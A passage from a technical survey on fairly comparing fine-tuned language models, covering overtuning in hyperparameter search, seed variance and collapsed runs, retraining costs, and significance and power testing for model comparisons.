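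More trials raised the odds of overtuning at first, but the effect levelled off. In the normal model above, a longer search still helps on average because the real part of the gain also grows with the number of trials, even though the search sometimes replaces a good configuration with a worse one. Schneider and colleagues found that a rule for stopping early reduced overtuning only a little, but they tested it only with five-fold cross-validation.

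### Search methods that learn from validation scores

Bayesian optimization uses earlier validation scores to choose which configurations to try next, so errors in those scores can misdirect the search. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) calls this adaptive overfitting and distinguishes it from selection-based overfitting, which comes from picking the best of many scores.

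They separated the two causes by averaging the inflation of every configuration proposed at a given step, not only the winners, over 100 repetitions of each search. Selection cannot explain a rise in this average as the search goes on. The average rose under Bayesian optimization on 41 of 48 classification datasets, none of them a language-model task. On one dataset, the configuration chosen after 250 steps had a validation score 2.2 points too high with a single validation set and 1.3 points too high with ten-fold cross-validation.

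A search method can inflate validation scores without choosing worse configurations. In the searches that Schneider and colleagues analysed, Bayesian optimization led to overtuning slightly more often than random search, but the resulting losses were smaller. One of the two Bayesian methods also found configurations that did better on new data. Bayesian optimization is therefore reasonable for a comparison if it is used for every pretrained model and the final scores come from separate test data.

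Agbaria measured both problems in fine-tuning, with 480 searches of 30 trials each. The searches covered four language models with 2 to 33 million parameters, two tasks, and two search methods, random search and a form of Bayesian optimization. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is favourable, the selected configuration's validation score was 0.2 points too high on average, and the loss from overtuning was 0.04 points. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the figures were just under 0.9 and 0.28 points.

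Most of the difference between the tasks probably comes from the size of their validation sets, 8,980 examples for SST-2 and 1,257 for BoolQ. At accuracies of about 90% and 70%, the noise in a single score is 0.3 points for SST-2 and 1.3 points for BoolQ. The measured inflation was about two thirds of this noise on both tasks, whereas choosing the best of 30 equally good configurations with independent errors would have inflated the score by twice the noise. One likely reason is that the configurations were scored on the same validation examples, so their errors were not independent. Another is that the search space was wide, with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001, and many configurations were too poor to win by luck.

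Bayesian optimization produced more inflation and overtuning than random search in these experiments. That partly conflicts with Schneider and colleagues, who found smaller losses from overtuning with Bayesian methods. The differences were small, and Agbaria notes that the data did not meet the assumptions of the significance test.

### Reporting the score used for selection

The developers of BERT and RoBERTa, two of the most widely used pretrained models, selected fine-tuned models using GLUE's development data. According to Fregonara and colleagues, BERT's developers searched exhaustively and chose the model with the best development score. On the smaller tasks, they also restarted training several times with different random numbers and kept the best run (see the next section). RoBERTa's developers kept the best checkpoint and reported its score on the same data.

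Such choices inflate scores on the development set, but not on GLUE's private test labels. A new model that is tuned and tested on separate data is therefore at a disadvantage when researchers compare it with published development scores. Fregonara and colleagues tested how large this disadvantage is, and whether a ranking is still valid if everyone tunes on the test data.

They used five benchmarks, three of which were GLUE tasks (RTE, MRPC and CoLA) and two of which were image or signal classification tasks. Each benchmark had eight models. On the GLUE tasks these were pretrained language models with 12 to 142 million parameters. For each model, they repeated the following procedure 30 times:

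1. Divide the labelled data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random configurations, each with its own seed.
3. Train a model with each configuration and record its accuracy on both the validation and the test set.
4. Compare the test accuracy of the model that did best on the validation set with that of the model that did best on the test set.

This makes 7,200 trained models per benchmark and 36,000 in total. The difference in the last step is how much tuning on the test data inflates the score. Since the validation and test sets were the same size and came from the same random split, the average difference also estimates how much a winning configuration's validation score exceeds its accuracy on new data.

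The measured inflation on the GLUE tasks was between a third and a half of what the formula gives for 30 equally good configurations with independent errors:

| Task | Examples in each set | Noise of one score | Excess by the formula | Average measured inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 509 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

For an image benchmark, Fregonara and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 new images that had not been used in tuning. On these images, tuning on the test set no longer gave an advantage. Models chosen on the test set scored 86.12%, and models chosen on the validation set scored 86.16%.

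### What happens to the ranking

The RTE results show why it matters that all models are tuned on the same data split. The last column gives each model's rank when it is tuned on the test data and the other seven are tuned on the validation data.

| Model | Test accuracy, tuned on validation data | Test accuracy, tuned on test data | Rank if it alone is tuned on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 73.62 | 74.88 | 1 |
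| DeBERTa-v3-small | 73.08 | 74.65 | 1 |
| XLNet-base | 68.53 | 70.45 | 3 |
| ALBERT-base | 68.35 | 70.03 | 3 |
| BERT-base | 67.85 | 69.60 | 3 |
| MobileBERT | 66.24 | 68.12 | 5 |
| ELECTRA-small | 64.97 | 66.52 | 6 |
| DistilBERT | 59.06 | 61.87 | 8 |

BERT-base, for example, moves from fifth place to third, and DeBERTa-v3-small from second to first. Across the five benchmarks, 18 of the 40 models gained at least one place in this way. Tuning all eight models on the test data, as in the third column, gives the same order on RTE as in the second column.

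When every model was tuned on test data instead of validation data, only two of the 40 model placements rose, each by one place. On MRPC, ELECTRA-small passed MobileBERT, which had led by 0.30 points. On CoLA, DistilBERT passed XLNet-base, which had led by 0.14 points. Both leads were far smaller than the run-to-run spread (1.34 points on MRPC and 0.88 on CoLA), so neither original order was well established. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.929 on these tasks and 1 on the other three, and the top model never changed.

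The ranking stayed the same because tuning on the test data raised all scores by similar amounts. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), which compares search methods rather than pretrained models, reports a similar pattern. All the methods looked somewhat better on validation data than on test data, but this would not have significantly changed the main conclusions. In the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, the gains were not perfectly even. On RTE, DistilBERT gained 2.8 points and RoBERTa-base 1.3, which narrowed the gap between them from 14.6 to 13.0 points. Tuning on test data can therefore distort the size of the difference between two models without changing which one scores higher.

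The rankings above are averages over 30 runs, but most published comparisons have only one search per model. Within single runs on the GLUE tasks, tuning all models on the test data reversed the order of 2.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models on average. Repeating the whole experiment with new data splits, configurations and seeds reversed more pairs, between 4.0 and 7.2.

Fregonara and colleagues also compared the inflation with the run-to-run spread, which here includes the effect of different data splits, searches and seeds. The average inflation was smaller than the spread for 35 of the 40 models. On the GLUE tasks it averaged 0.7 to 1.0 times the spread, with a maximum of 1.25 for DistilBERT on RTE. This comparison understates how much the inflation matters, because averaging over ten independent runs divides the random error by about three but leaves the inflation unchanged.

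The result therefore supports comparing scores from test-tuned models only with other scores from the same procedure. Every model in the experiment had 30 trials. If one model had 30 and another five, their scores would no longer be inflated equally. The experiment also used only random search, and a method that learns from earlier scores could exploit the test data more. The language models and datasets were small. Larger test sets should reduce the inflation, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would be equally uniform for models with billions of parameters.

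### A correction for the winner's curse

Statisticians call the inflation of a selected maximum the winner's curse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction for searches over prompts and programs built around a language model. Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has produced a fixed shortlist of candidates, and needs a pool of examples that the search has not used. It then works as follows:

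1. Divide the pool at random into two halves.
2. Score every candidate on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with higher weights for better candidates.
3. Score every candidate on the second half and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat with other random divisions (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.

No example affects both the weights and the score within the same division, so a lucky score on the first half does not carry over to the second. To get confidence intervals, SIREN repeatedly assigns random weights to the examples and records how much the result varies. This variation includes each example's effect on the choice of configuration as well as on the final score.

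Zhang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and law questions with 11 open-weight models, two prompt-search methods and four search budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. The winner's ordinary score exceeded their reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

These figures overstate the benefit because the reference value is close to a plain average over the shortlist, not the accuracy of the winner. Each candidate's weight is proportional to e^s, where s is its score between 0 and 1, so a candidate that scores five points higher gets only about 5% more weight. The best candidate should score higher than that average even without any luck. When Zhang and colleagues used new data to compare each method with its own target, the winner's ordinary score was off by an average of 0.22 points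 and SIREN's result by 0.24. Each method was right in 165 of 176 cases about whether the tuned prompt was better than the default.

The procedure could be applied to fine-tuning without new training runs, because it needs only each candidate's score on each example, which a researcher can compute once from the saved models of a search. Nobody has tested it on fine-tuning, however, and it suits that use poorly in two ways. Someone who fine-tunes a model wants to use the best configuration, not a nearly even mixture of 30. Weights that favor the top-scoring candidates more strongly would bring the method closer to that aim, but the theory requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores. In a simulation with nearly tied candidates, intervals based on always picking the top candidate contained the true value only 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for the smooth weights.

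A simpler version is to choose the best saved model on one half of the validation data, score it on the other half, and average over many random splits. This removes the excess from the estimate, although choosing on half the data is noisier. It is mainly useful when there are too few labelled examples for a separate test set. If there is an adequate test set that had no part in the choice, scoring the chosen model on it once already gives an unbiased result for that trained model. Neither approach shows how the configuration would do with another seed, because neither retrains the models.

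## Retraining the chosen configuration

A search ends with a winning trial, which is one fine-tuning run with one seed. Its score depends on both the configuration and the seed. To separate their effects, researchers fine-tune the pretrained model several more times with the winning configuration and new seeds, and score every run on the test set.

### What a new seed changes

Every run starts from the same pretrained weights. When researchers adapt BERT-large to a classification task, only the added final layer, with about 2,000 of the model's 340 million weights, starts from random values. With LoRA, the random seed sets the starting values of one of the two added matrices, and the other starts at zero. The seed also determines the order of the training examples and which parts of the network dropout switches off at each update. Small differences at the start change all later updates, so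 two runs end with different weights.

Fixing the seed does not always reproduce a run. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results with different graphics cards and software versions. On one of their five tasks, results varied even when they fixed every seed.

The winning trial tends to have a lucky seed, for the same reason that its validation score tends to be too high. A separate test set corrects for luck with the validation examples but not for luck with the seed, because a lucky seed can produce a model that really is better. Suppose that 30 configurations are equally good, that the seed changes a model's true accuracy by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that validation scores have independent errors of 2 points. The best validation score is 2.04 × √(1.5² + 2²), or 5.1 points, above the average. The seed accounts for 1.5²/(1.5² + 2²), or 36%, of this lead, so the winning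 trial will score about 1.8 points higher on the test set than new runs with the same configuration. After a search of only five trials, this gap is 1.0 points. A model tuned with 30 trials would therefore beat an equally good model tuned with five by 0.8 points, even on a separate test set.

New runs remove this advantage. Someone who just wants a good model for their own use can still keep the winning trial.

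### Fine-tuning BERT 2,100 times

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times with one configuration. They used separate seeds for the new layer's weights and the order of the examples, and trained with every combination of the two. This gave 625 runs each on RTE, MRPC and CoLA (25 × 25) and 225 on the much larger SST-2 (15 × 15). They reported only validation scores.

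The standard deviation was 6.9 points on RTE, 6.1 on MRPC and 10.1 on CoLA, but only 0.3 on SST-2. Fixing the seed for either the initial weights or the data order hardly reduced it. On RTE, it was 6.6 points when only the data order changed and 6.7 when only the initial weights did. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a similar pattern in pretraining, with five runs for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Using the same data order for every run therefore does little to stabilize results.

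The best of the 625 BERT runs on MRPC scored 91.4, beating the published scores of the newer models RoBERTa and ALBERT (both 90.9). On RTE, the best run scored 77.3, about seven points above earlier results for BERT. Nobody had trained the newer models with hundreds of seeds, so the MRPC result does not show that BERT is the better model on that task. An unequal number of seeds can reverse a ranking, just as an unequal search budget can.

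### Why some runs collapsed

Much of the spread on the three small tasks came from runs that learned almost nothing. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, 2020) call a run failed if its final accuracy is no higher than always guessing the most common class would give. Researchers had blamed failed runs on small datasets, or on the model forgetting what it had learned in pretraining.

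Mosbach and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by cutting three tasks to 1,000 training examples each. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed. When they trained for as many updates as on the full dataset, only one of 75 runs failed (25 seeds per task). The number of updates therefore mattered more than the number of examples. Forgetting seemed to result from failure rather than cause it. In failed runs, the training loss stayed close to that of random guessing, and the lower layers received almost no training signal.

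One cause was a missing correction in the optimizer. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's slope and squared slope, and both averages start at zero. The squared average takes longer to reach its proper level, and because Adam divides by its square root, the first steps are too large. The standard version of Adam therefore multiplies the step at update t by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

BERT's developers left out this correction factor, and several popular software libraries copied their version. At the tenth update the factor is 0.15, so the uncorrected step is 6.5 times too large. Three epochs on RTE take about 470 updates at a batch size of 16, and even the last step is 1.6 times too large. On large datasets, most training happens after the factor is close to 1.

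*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* identified the same cause independently. Without the correction, 48% of 50 runs on RTE scored below 55%, close to guessing. Mosbach and colleagues recommend using the correction and training for 20 epochs on small datasets. These are their validation results for BERT-large with 25 seeds:

| Task | Old recipe: average | Standard deviation | Best run | New recipe: average | Standard deviation | Best run |
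|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 84.0 | 3.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 0.8 | 91.7 |
| CoLA | 45.6 | 25.6 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 | 65.3 |

The new recipe raised the average RTE score by 16 points but the best run's score by less than four. A comparison under the old recipe would mostly have measured how often each model collapsed, a failure that better training settings could largely prevent. The remaining spread comes from runs that fit the training data equally well but perform differently on new data.

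Some runs still collapse. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten runs of RoBERTa on one dataset averaged 69.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. On another dataset, one of the ten runs identified no positive examples correctly.

### Scores and individual predictions

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE and tested on the development sets. They report a "variance" that their formula defines as a standard deviation. It ranged from 0.07 points on QQP, a large task on detecting duplicate questions, to 18.2 points on the SuperGLUE version of RTE.

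The figure for RTE probably reflects collapsed runs. The average accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 84.0% for the GLUE version of the same task. Three runs at 84.5% and two at 47.3%, which is about what a model gets by always choosing the less common class, would produce the reported average and standard deviation. No run would then have scored near the average. More training data might not prevent this, since the correlation across tasks between training-set size and spread was only −0.25.

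Zhou and colleagues also measured how often two runs give the same answer to the same question. On BoolQ, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but two runs disagreed on 5.2% of the questions. On average, each run was right on 2.6% of the questions where the other was wrong, so the differences cancelled out in overall accuracy. On WiC, two runs disagreed on 21% of the examples.

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, found the same contrast on MNLI with five sizes of BERT. A new fine-tuning seed changed 7% to 9% of the predictions, while the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.2 or 0.3 points. These changes make it hard to tell which examples one model handles better than another. In a single pair of runs, BERT-large was right on 7% of examples that BERT-base got wrong, and wrong on 4.5% that BERT-base got right.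 But two runs of BERT-base differed on 8.5% of examples. Comparing models on particular examples therefore requires several runs of each, even when a single run gives a fairly precise overall score.

### Whether to tune the seed

In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) argues that researchers should tune the seed like any other hyperparameter. If the aim is to compare the best models that two architectures can produce, a fixed or randomly chosen seed underestimates both. Bethard examined 85 language-processing papers that mention random seeds and classed the use of seeds in 48 as risky. Half of these used a single fixed seed, and the other half compared models by varying only the seed. Another 12 papers used seeds to select a model, which Bethard considers safe.

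The objection to a single fixed seed is sound, but comparisons of pretrained models should address it by averaging over seeds rather than choosing the best one. Other people can reuse a good learning rate because it usually works about as well with another seed and often with similar data, whereas a lucky seed helps only with one combination of data, software and settings. Choosing the best of several seeds also favours the model whose scores vary most, even if its average is lower.

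The evidence that certain seeds are better than others is mixed. Dodge and colleagues found significant differences between the best and worst seeds on all four tasks, and one set of initial weights was among the top three on every task. However, they picked the best and worst seeds after seeing the results. After a standard correction for the number of possible pairs (300 with 25 seeds, but 105 on SST-2), only two of the eight differences remain significant. Zhou and colleagues found that no seed was consistently better across their 13 tasks, not even seed 42, a popular choice reputed to give good results.

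For runs that don't collapse, much of the apparent advantage of a good seed may be luck with the validation examples. The MNLI development set has about 9,800 examples. If a new seed changed the result on 8.5% of them independently, without making the model better or worse overall, accuracy would have a standard deviation of √(0.085/(2 × 9,800)), or 0.2 points. Zhong and colleagues measured about the same standard deviation, so the seed with the highest score would probably have little or no advantage on new examples.

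*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* tested seed selection by repeatedly drawing a number of runs at random from 50 per task, choosing the one with the best validation score and recording its test score. As the number of runs drawn increased, the validation score kept rising, but the test score eventually began to fall. The paper recommends choosing from five or ten runs. The validation sets were small, with about 139 examples for RTE, and larger ones should make selection less harmful.

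Researchers can restart training and keep the best run in a fair comparison if doing so is part of the procedure they are testing. They then need to give each model the same number of restarts and repeat the whole process, including the restarts, to find the procedure's average result for each model.

### Variation beyond the seed

Bethard's criticism of comparisons that vary only the seed is stronger, since such comparisons cover only some of the sources of variation in results. Bouthillier and colleagues measured several of these sources separately on five tasks, including SST-2 and RTE with BERT. For each source within training, they trained the model 200 times, changing the random values for that source and keeping everything else fixed. For the hyperparameter search, they ran each of three search methods 20 times independently, with 200 trials per run.

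- **Data sampling:** drawing new training and test sets caused the most variation. Its size was close to what the formula for test-set noise predicts, so most of it probably came from the limited number of test examples.
- **Initial weights:** these usually caused less than half as much variation as data sampling.
- **Data order:** this had about the same effect as the initial weights.
- **The search:** repeating it also caused about as much variation as changing the initial weights, on average. In most cases this variation stopped shrinking before the 50th trial, so a longer search would not have removed it.

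These amounts do not simply add up, because the sources interact.

Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 100 times, including the search, which took 1,070 hours. That was 51 times as long as searching once and training 100 times with the chosen configuration, which took 21 hours. They then tested how the accuracy of the faster method depended on which sources of randomness they varied between the 100 runs.

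Varying only the initial weights, which is common practice, helped little. Even on RTE, where it worked best, the average of 100 runs was only about as accurate as the average of two full repetitions. Varying only the data split was as accurate as between two and ten full repetitions, depending on the task. Varying everything except the search was as accurate as between two and 100, and took no more computation than varying the initial weights alone. However, it matched the full method on only one task, which did not involve a language model.

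Using a new data split for each run makes the individual scores vary more but their average more accurate, because the effects of unusually easy and unusually hard splits partly cancel. When all the runs share one split, averaging cannot remove that split's effect on the scores.

If researchers run a single search and then retrain on new splits, some of the new test examples will have been in the search's training or validation data and will already have influenced the choice of configuration. This effect is probably small, but researchers can avoid it by keeping the test set fixed and redrawing only the training and validation sets. The noise from the test set then remains, although much of it cancels in comparisons between models tested on the same examples.

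### The limit on what retraining can achieve

Let s be the standard deviation of a single score when everything varies, including the search, and let ρ be the correlation between two runs that share a search. Each score then has a shared part with variance ρs² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)s². Averaging k runs divides only the separate part by k, so the variance of the average is

s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

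The square root of this is the standard error, which is the typical error of the average. For s = 1.5 points, it is:

| Runs | Independent (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

If the correlation ρ between runs is 0.3, the standard error of five runs is 0.99 points, compared with 0.67 if they were independent. More retraining cannot reduce it below 0.82. Even unlimited retraining after one search gives at most the precision of 1/ρ full repetitions. For RTE, retraining with only the initial weights varied is equivalent to two full repetitions, which implies a ρ of about 0.5.

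Researchers cannot see this problem in the scores. Runs that share a search differ only in their separate parts, so in this example their standard deviation would be about 1.25 points instead of 1.5. Dividing it by √5, as researchers usually do, gives a standard error of 0.56, little more than half the correct value. Estimating ρ requires at least two searches, and few comparisons include more than one.

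### What to report

The average is the main result, because it estimates what someone can expect from one new run. The standard deviation describes how much single runs differ:

standard deviation = √(Σ(x − average)² / (k − 1))

Zhou and colleagues calculate the standard deviation over k runs by dividing by k instead of k − 1, which makes it about 11% lower with five runs. If the runs are independent, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √k. Papers often write "±" without saying which of these they are reporting, although with five runs the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error.

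With so few runs, a paper can list every score. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for two ways of fine-tuning a model on trivia questions. One method had accuracies of 52.2%, 52.2% and 52.0%, and the other had 69.9%, 66.5%, 67.0% and 66.5%. The second method has an average of 67.5%, a median of 66.8% and a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and much of the spread comes from the 69.9% run. The first method's standard deviation is only 0.1 points, so it would be wrong to assume that both methods vary equally.

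Collapsed runs make the full list even more important. Suppose five runs on RTE score 72, 71, 70, 69 and 53. The average is 67.0, the median 70 and the standard deviation 7.9. Without the collapsed run, the average is 70.5 and the standard deviation 1.3. The paper should state that one run in five collapsed and give the average both with and without it. It should define collapse before the runs, for example by using the definition from Mosbach and colleagues. If the researcher restarts collapsed runs, the same rule should apply to every model, and the restarts should count towards that model's compute. If a model collapses often, it is better to lower its learning rate or lengthen its warm-up and then retrain it from the start with new seeds.

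Every spread also needs a statement of what varied. Many published error bars come from a single trained model and cover only the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between LoRA runs with different seeds was about twice as large as this error bar. Randomly sampling a model's answers adds further variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness score of a small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five runs with the same data and settings. This was the most extreme case, and random sampling of the answers may have contributed.

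### Pretraining seeds

Retraining always starts from the same released weights, so the spread in results doesn't include variation from pretraining. To study that variation, *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different initial weights and data orders, then fine-tuned each version five times per task. One pretraining run took about 1,728 hours of computing on Google's TPU chips, so such experiments are rare.

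The pretraining seed affected some measures more than others. On a pronoun resolution test, accuracy was fairly stable, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points. The test also measures gender bias by correlating a model's errors for different occupations with the share of women in them. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining seeds. A large part of this range came from the pretraining seed, and part came from training the pronoun classifier.

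Sellam and colleagues then continued pretraining each of the 25 models on text with swapped gender pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. A study that compared one original model with one treated model, pretrained separately, could easily have found no improvement or a much larger one. They also compared this treatment with pretraining on the altered text from the start. The difference between the treatments was significant when they accounted only for the choice of pretraining seeds, but not when they also accounted for the choice of test examples.

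Someone choosing between two released models does not need to consider pretraining seeds, because everyone downloads the same weights. Pretraining seeds matter for claims about why one model is better, for example that its architecture or pretraining method is superior. A paper that makes such claims should report the spread across pretraining runs separately from the spread across fine-tuning runs. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026), which studies models of DNA, does so with three fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model and three separate pretraining runs, each fine-tuned once.

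### The cost of retraining

Suppose a researcher compares five models on four tasks, with 12 configurations per search and five retrains. Each of the 20 combinations of model and task takes 12 + 5 runs, for a total of 340. Repeating the whole search five times takes 20 × 12 × 5, or 1,200 runs, if the winning trials provide the final scores, but those scores would still benefit from lucky seeds. Adding one new run after each search, as in the full procedure of Bouthillier and colleagues, brings the total to 1,300, which is 3.8 times as many runs as with a single search. Their factor of 51 was much larger because they used 100 repetitions and longer searches. With five repetitions, the factor stays below five however long each search is.

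There are also options in between. The standard errors below assume an s of 1.5 points and a ρ of 0.3, with the correlation coming entirely from the shared search:

| Plan for each model and task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One search, five retrains | 340 | 0.99 |
| One search, 18 retrains | 600 | 0.87 |
| Two searches, three retrains after each | 600 | 0.77 |
| Five searches, one retrain after each | 1,300 | 0.67 |

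With 600 runs, a second search is more useful than 13 more retrains. It also shows whether the two searches lead to similar test scores, which retraining after a single search cannot show.

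## Deciding whether one model is better than another

After retraining, each model has an average test score and a run-to-run spread. Suppose that model A averages 85.0 and model B 84.2 over five retrains each, and that both have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With standard deviations s_A and s_B and k runs per model, the standard error of the gap is

√(s_A²/k + s_B²/k)

Here the standard error of the gap is √(1.44/5 + 1.44/5), or 0.76 points, so the gap of 0.8 points is about one standard error. In a t-test, the usual test for comparing two averages, a gap between two sets of five runs is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds 2.31 standard errors, or 1.75 points here. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead over B runs from −0.95 to 2.55 points, so B could be the better model.

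### Power

A significance test can find a difference between equally good models (a Type I error) or miss a real difference (a Type II error). Researchers set the Type I error rate in advance, usually at 5%. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference, and researchers conventionally aim for at least 80%. *NLPStatTest* (2020), which describes a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, notes that power analysis is standard practice in psychology and clinical trials but rare in language processing.

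If A's true lead is 0.8 points, five retrains each give a significant result only about 15% of the time. The number of runs per model for a chosen power is roughly

k = 2 · (s/δ)² · (z₁ + z₂)²

where s is the standard deviation and δ the true gap. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. The example gives 2 × 2.25 × 7.85, or about 36 runs per model. Halving the gap quadruples this number. Five runs each reach 80% power only if the true gap is about 2.4 points.

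These figures assume independent runs, so they are too optimistic if all 36 retrains follow a single search.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) advises against calculating power from the gap observed in the same experiment, because a gap that is large by luck makes the experiment look more powerful than it was. It is better to choose δ beforehand, as the smallest gap that would matter in practice.

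Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. In the example, the observed gap has to exceed 1.75 points to be significant, which is more than twice the true gap. Any significant result in A's favour therefore exaggerates its lead, and occasionally a significant result will favour B.

Card and colleagues estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that each GLUE test set could detect with 80% power. They compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new best result:

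| Task | Test examples | Smallest detectable gain | Average reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On MRPC and SST-2, typical gains were too small to detect, and the paper suggests that researchers consider no longer using either task to compare models. Most of the papers it examined reported no significance test on the test data. It estimates that only 46% of their comparisons had adequate statistical power and that about 51% would have been significant. These estimates treat each trained model as fixed and account only for the noise from a limited number of test examples, so they are too optimistic for comparing pretrained models across seeds.

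### Pairing test examples and runs

For two trained models with the same test examples, the standard test is McNemar's. If A alone is right on b examples and B alone on c, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that A scores two points higher than B on 1,000 examples. If A alone is right on 60 and B alone on 40, the statistic is 400/100, or 4.0, which is just significant. If the counts are 100 and 80, the gap is the same but the statistic is only 2.2.

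Power therefore depends on how often the models agree as well as on the gap. Card and colleagues estimate it by simulation:

1. Assume a true gap and a rate of agreement.
2. Generate thousands of artificial test sets with those properties.
3. Run the test on each.
4. Count how often it finds a significant difference in the right direction.

The rate of agreement can be estimated from the validation data. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark, agreement between pairs of models on the validation data correlated at 0.99 with their agreement on the test data.

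Researchers can also pair whole runs, with both models sharing one random data split in their first run, another in their second, and so on. With a standard deviation of s for each model and a correlation of r between paired scores, the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of

s · √(2(1 − r))

If the two models' paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 18 pairs give the same power as 36 unpaired runs of each model. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing every source of variation where possible. Sharing a seed for the initial weights helps little when the models have different architectures, but it does no harm.

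### The hierarchical bootstrap

McNemar's test ignores variation between runs, and a t-test on retrains with one fixed test set ignores the choice of test examples. A hierarchical bootstrap covers both by resampling at each level. For two models with five runs each, it works like this:

1. Draw five of A's runs at random with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for B.
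2. Draw as many test examples as the test set contains, again with replacement, and use this draw for both models.
3. Recompute the score of every drawn run on the drawn examples, and average the scores for each model.
4. Subtract B's average from A's.
5. Repeat the first four steps, for example 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level. Recomputing the score matters for measures such as F1, which are not simple averages over examples.

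Sellam and colleagues developed a version of this method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for experiments with several pretraining seeds. When two models share their pretraining seeds, for instance because one is a modified copy of the other, the method draws the same seeds for both. Otherwise it draws seeds for each model separately, which gives a conservative interval unless the two models' errors are negatively correlated. Sellam and colleagues consider such a correlation unlikely.

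With only a few runs, the interval is too narrow. Resampling five values understates the standard error of their average by about 11%, and the method does not account for uncertainty in the estimated spread. In the opening example, resampling only the runs would give an interval of roughly ±1.33 points, compared with ±1.75 from the t-test. The problem is smaller when most of the noise comes from the test examples.

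### The probability that A beats B in one run

With enough runs, even a very small difference becomes statistically significant, whether or not it matters. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore propose estimating the probability that A scores higher than B in a single run of each. The estimate is the share of paired runs in which A scores higher. In the opening example, with normally distributed scores and no pairing, a true lead of 0.8 points means A scores higher 68% of the time.

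They recommend a threshold γ of 0.75, which separated random fluctuations from published improvements well on their five tasks. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, this corresponds to a lead of about 1.14 points. The necessary number of runs is

N = ((z_α + z_β) / (√6 · (γ − 0.5)))²

where z_α and z_β are both 1.645 if the researcher accepts a 5% risk of each type of error. This gives 29 runs per model. Detecting a probability of 0.6 would take 181.

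The researcher then calculates a confidence interval for the probability by resampling the pairs. The result is significant if the lower end is above 0.5, and "meaningful" if the upper end is above 0.75. The second condition requires only that the data do not rule out a probability above 0.75. Winning 20 of 29 pairs, or 69%, meets both conditions.

Bouthillier and colleagues tested the rule in simulations with 50 runs per model. It gave false positives in about 5% of cases and missed about 30% of meaningful differences. Comparing one run of each model gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of meaningful differences. Requiring the averages to differ by about two standard deviations missed around 90%. This required gap stayed the same however many runs there were, whereas in a t-test it shrinks as runs accumulate, so the last result isn't a fair test of comparing averages in general.

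### Almost stochastic order

Two models can have similar average scores but very different distributions of scores. *Deep Dominance* (Dror, Shlomov and Reichart, 2019) starts from a strict criterion called stochastic order. Model A meets it if its lowest score is at least as high as model B's lowest, its median is at least as high as B's median, and the same holds at every other quantile.

Real models rarely meet this criterion, so the paper measures how far they are from it. Let A(t) and B(t) be the scores below which a share t of each model's runs falls. The violation ratio is

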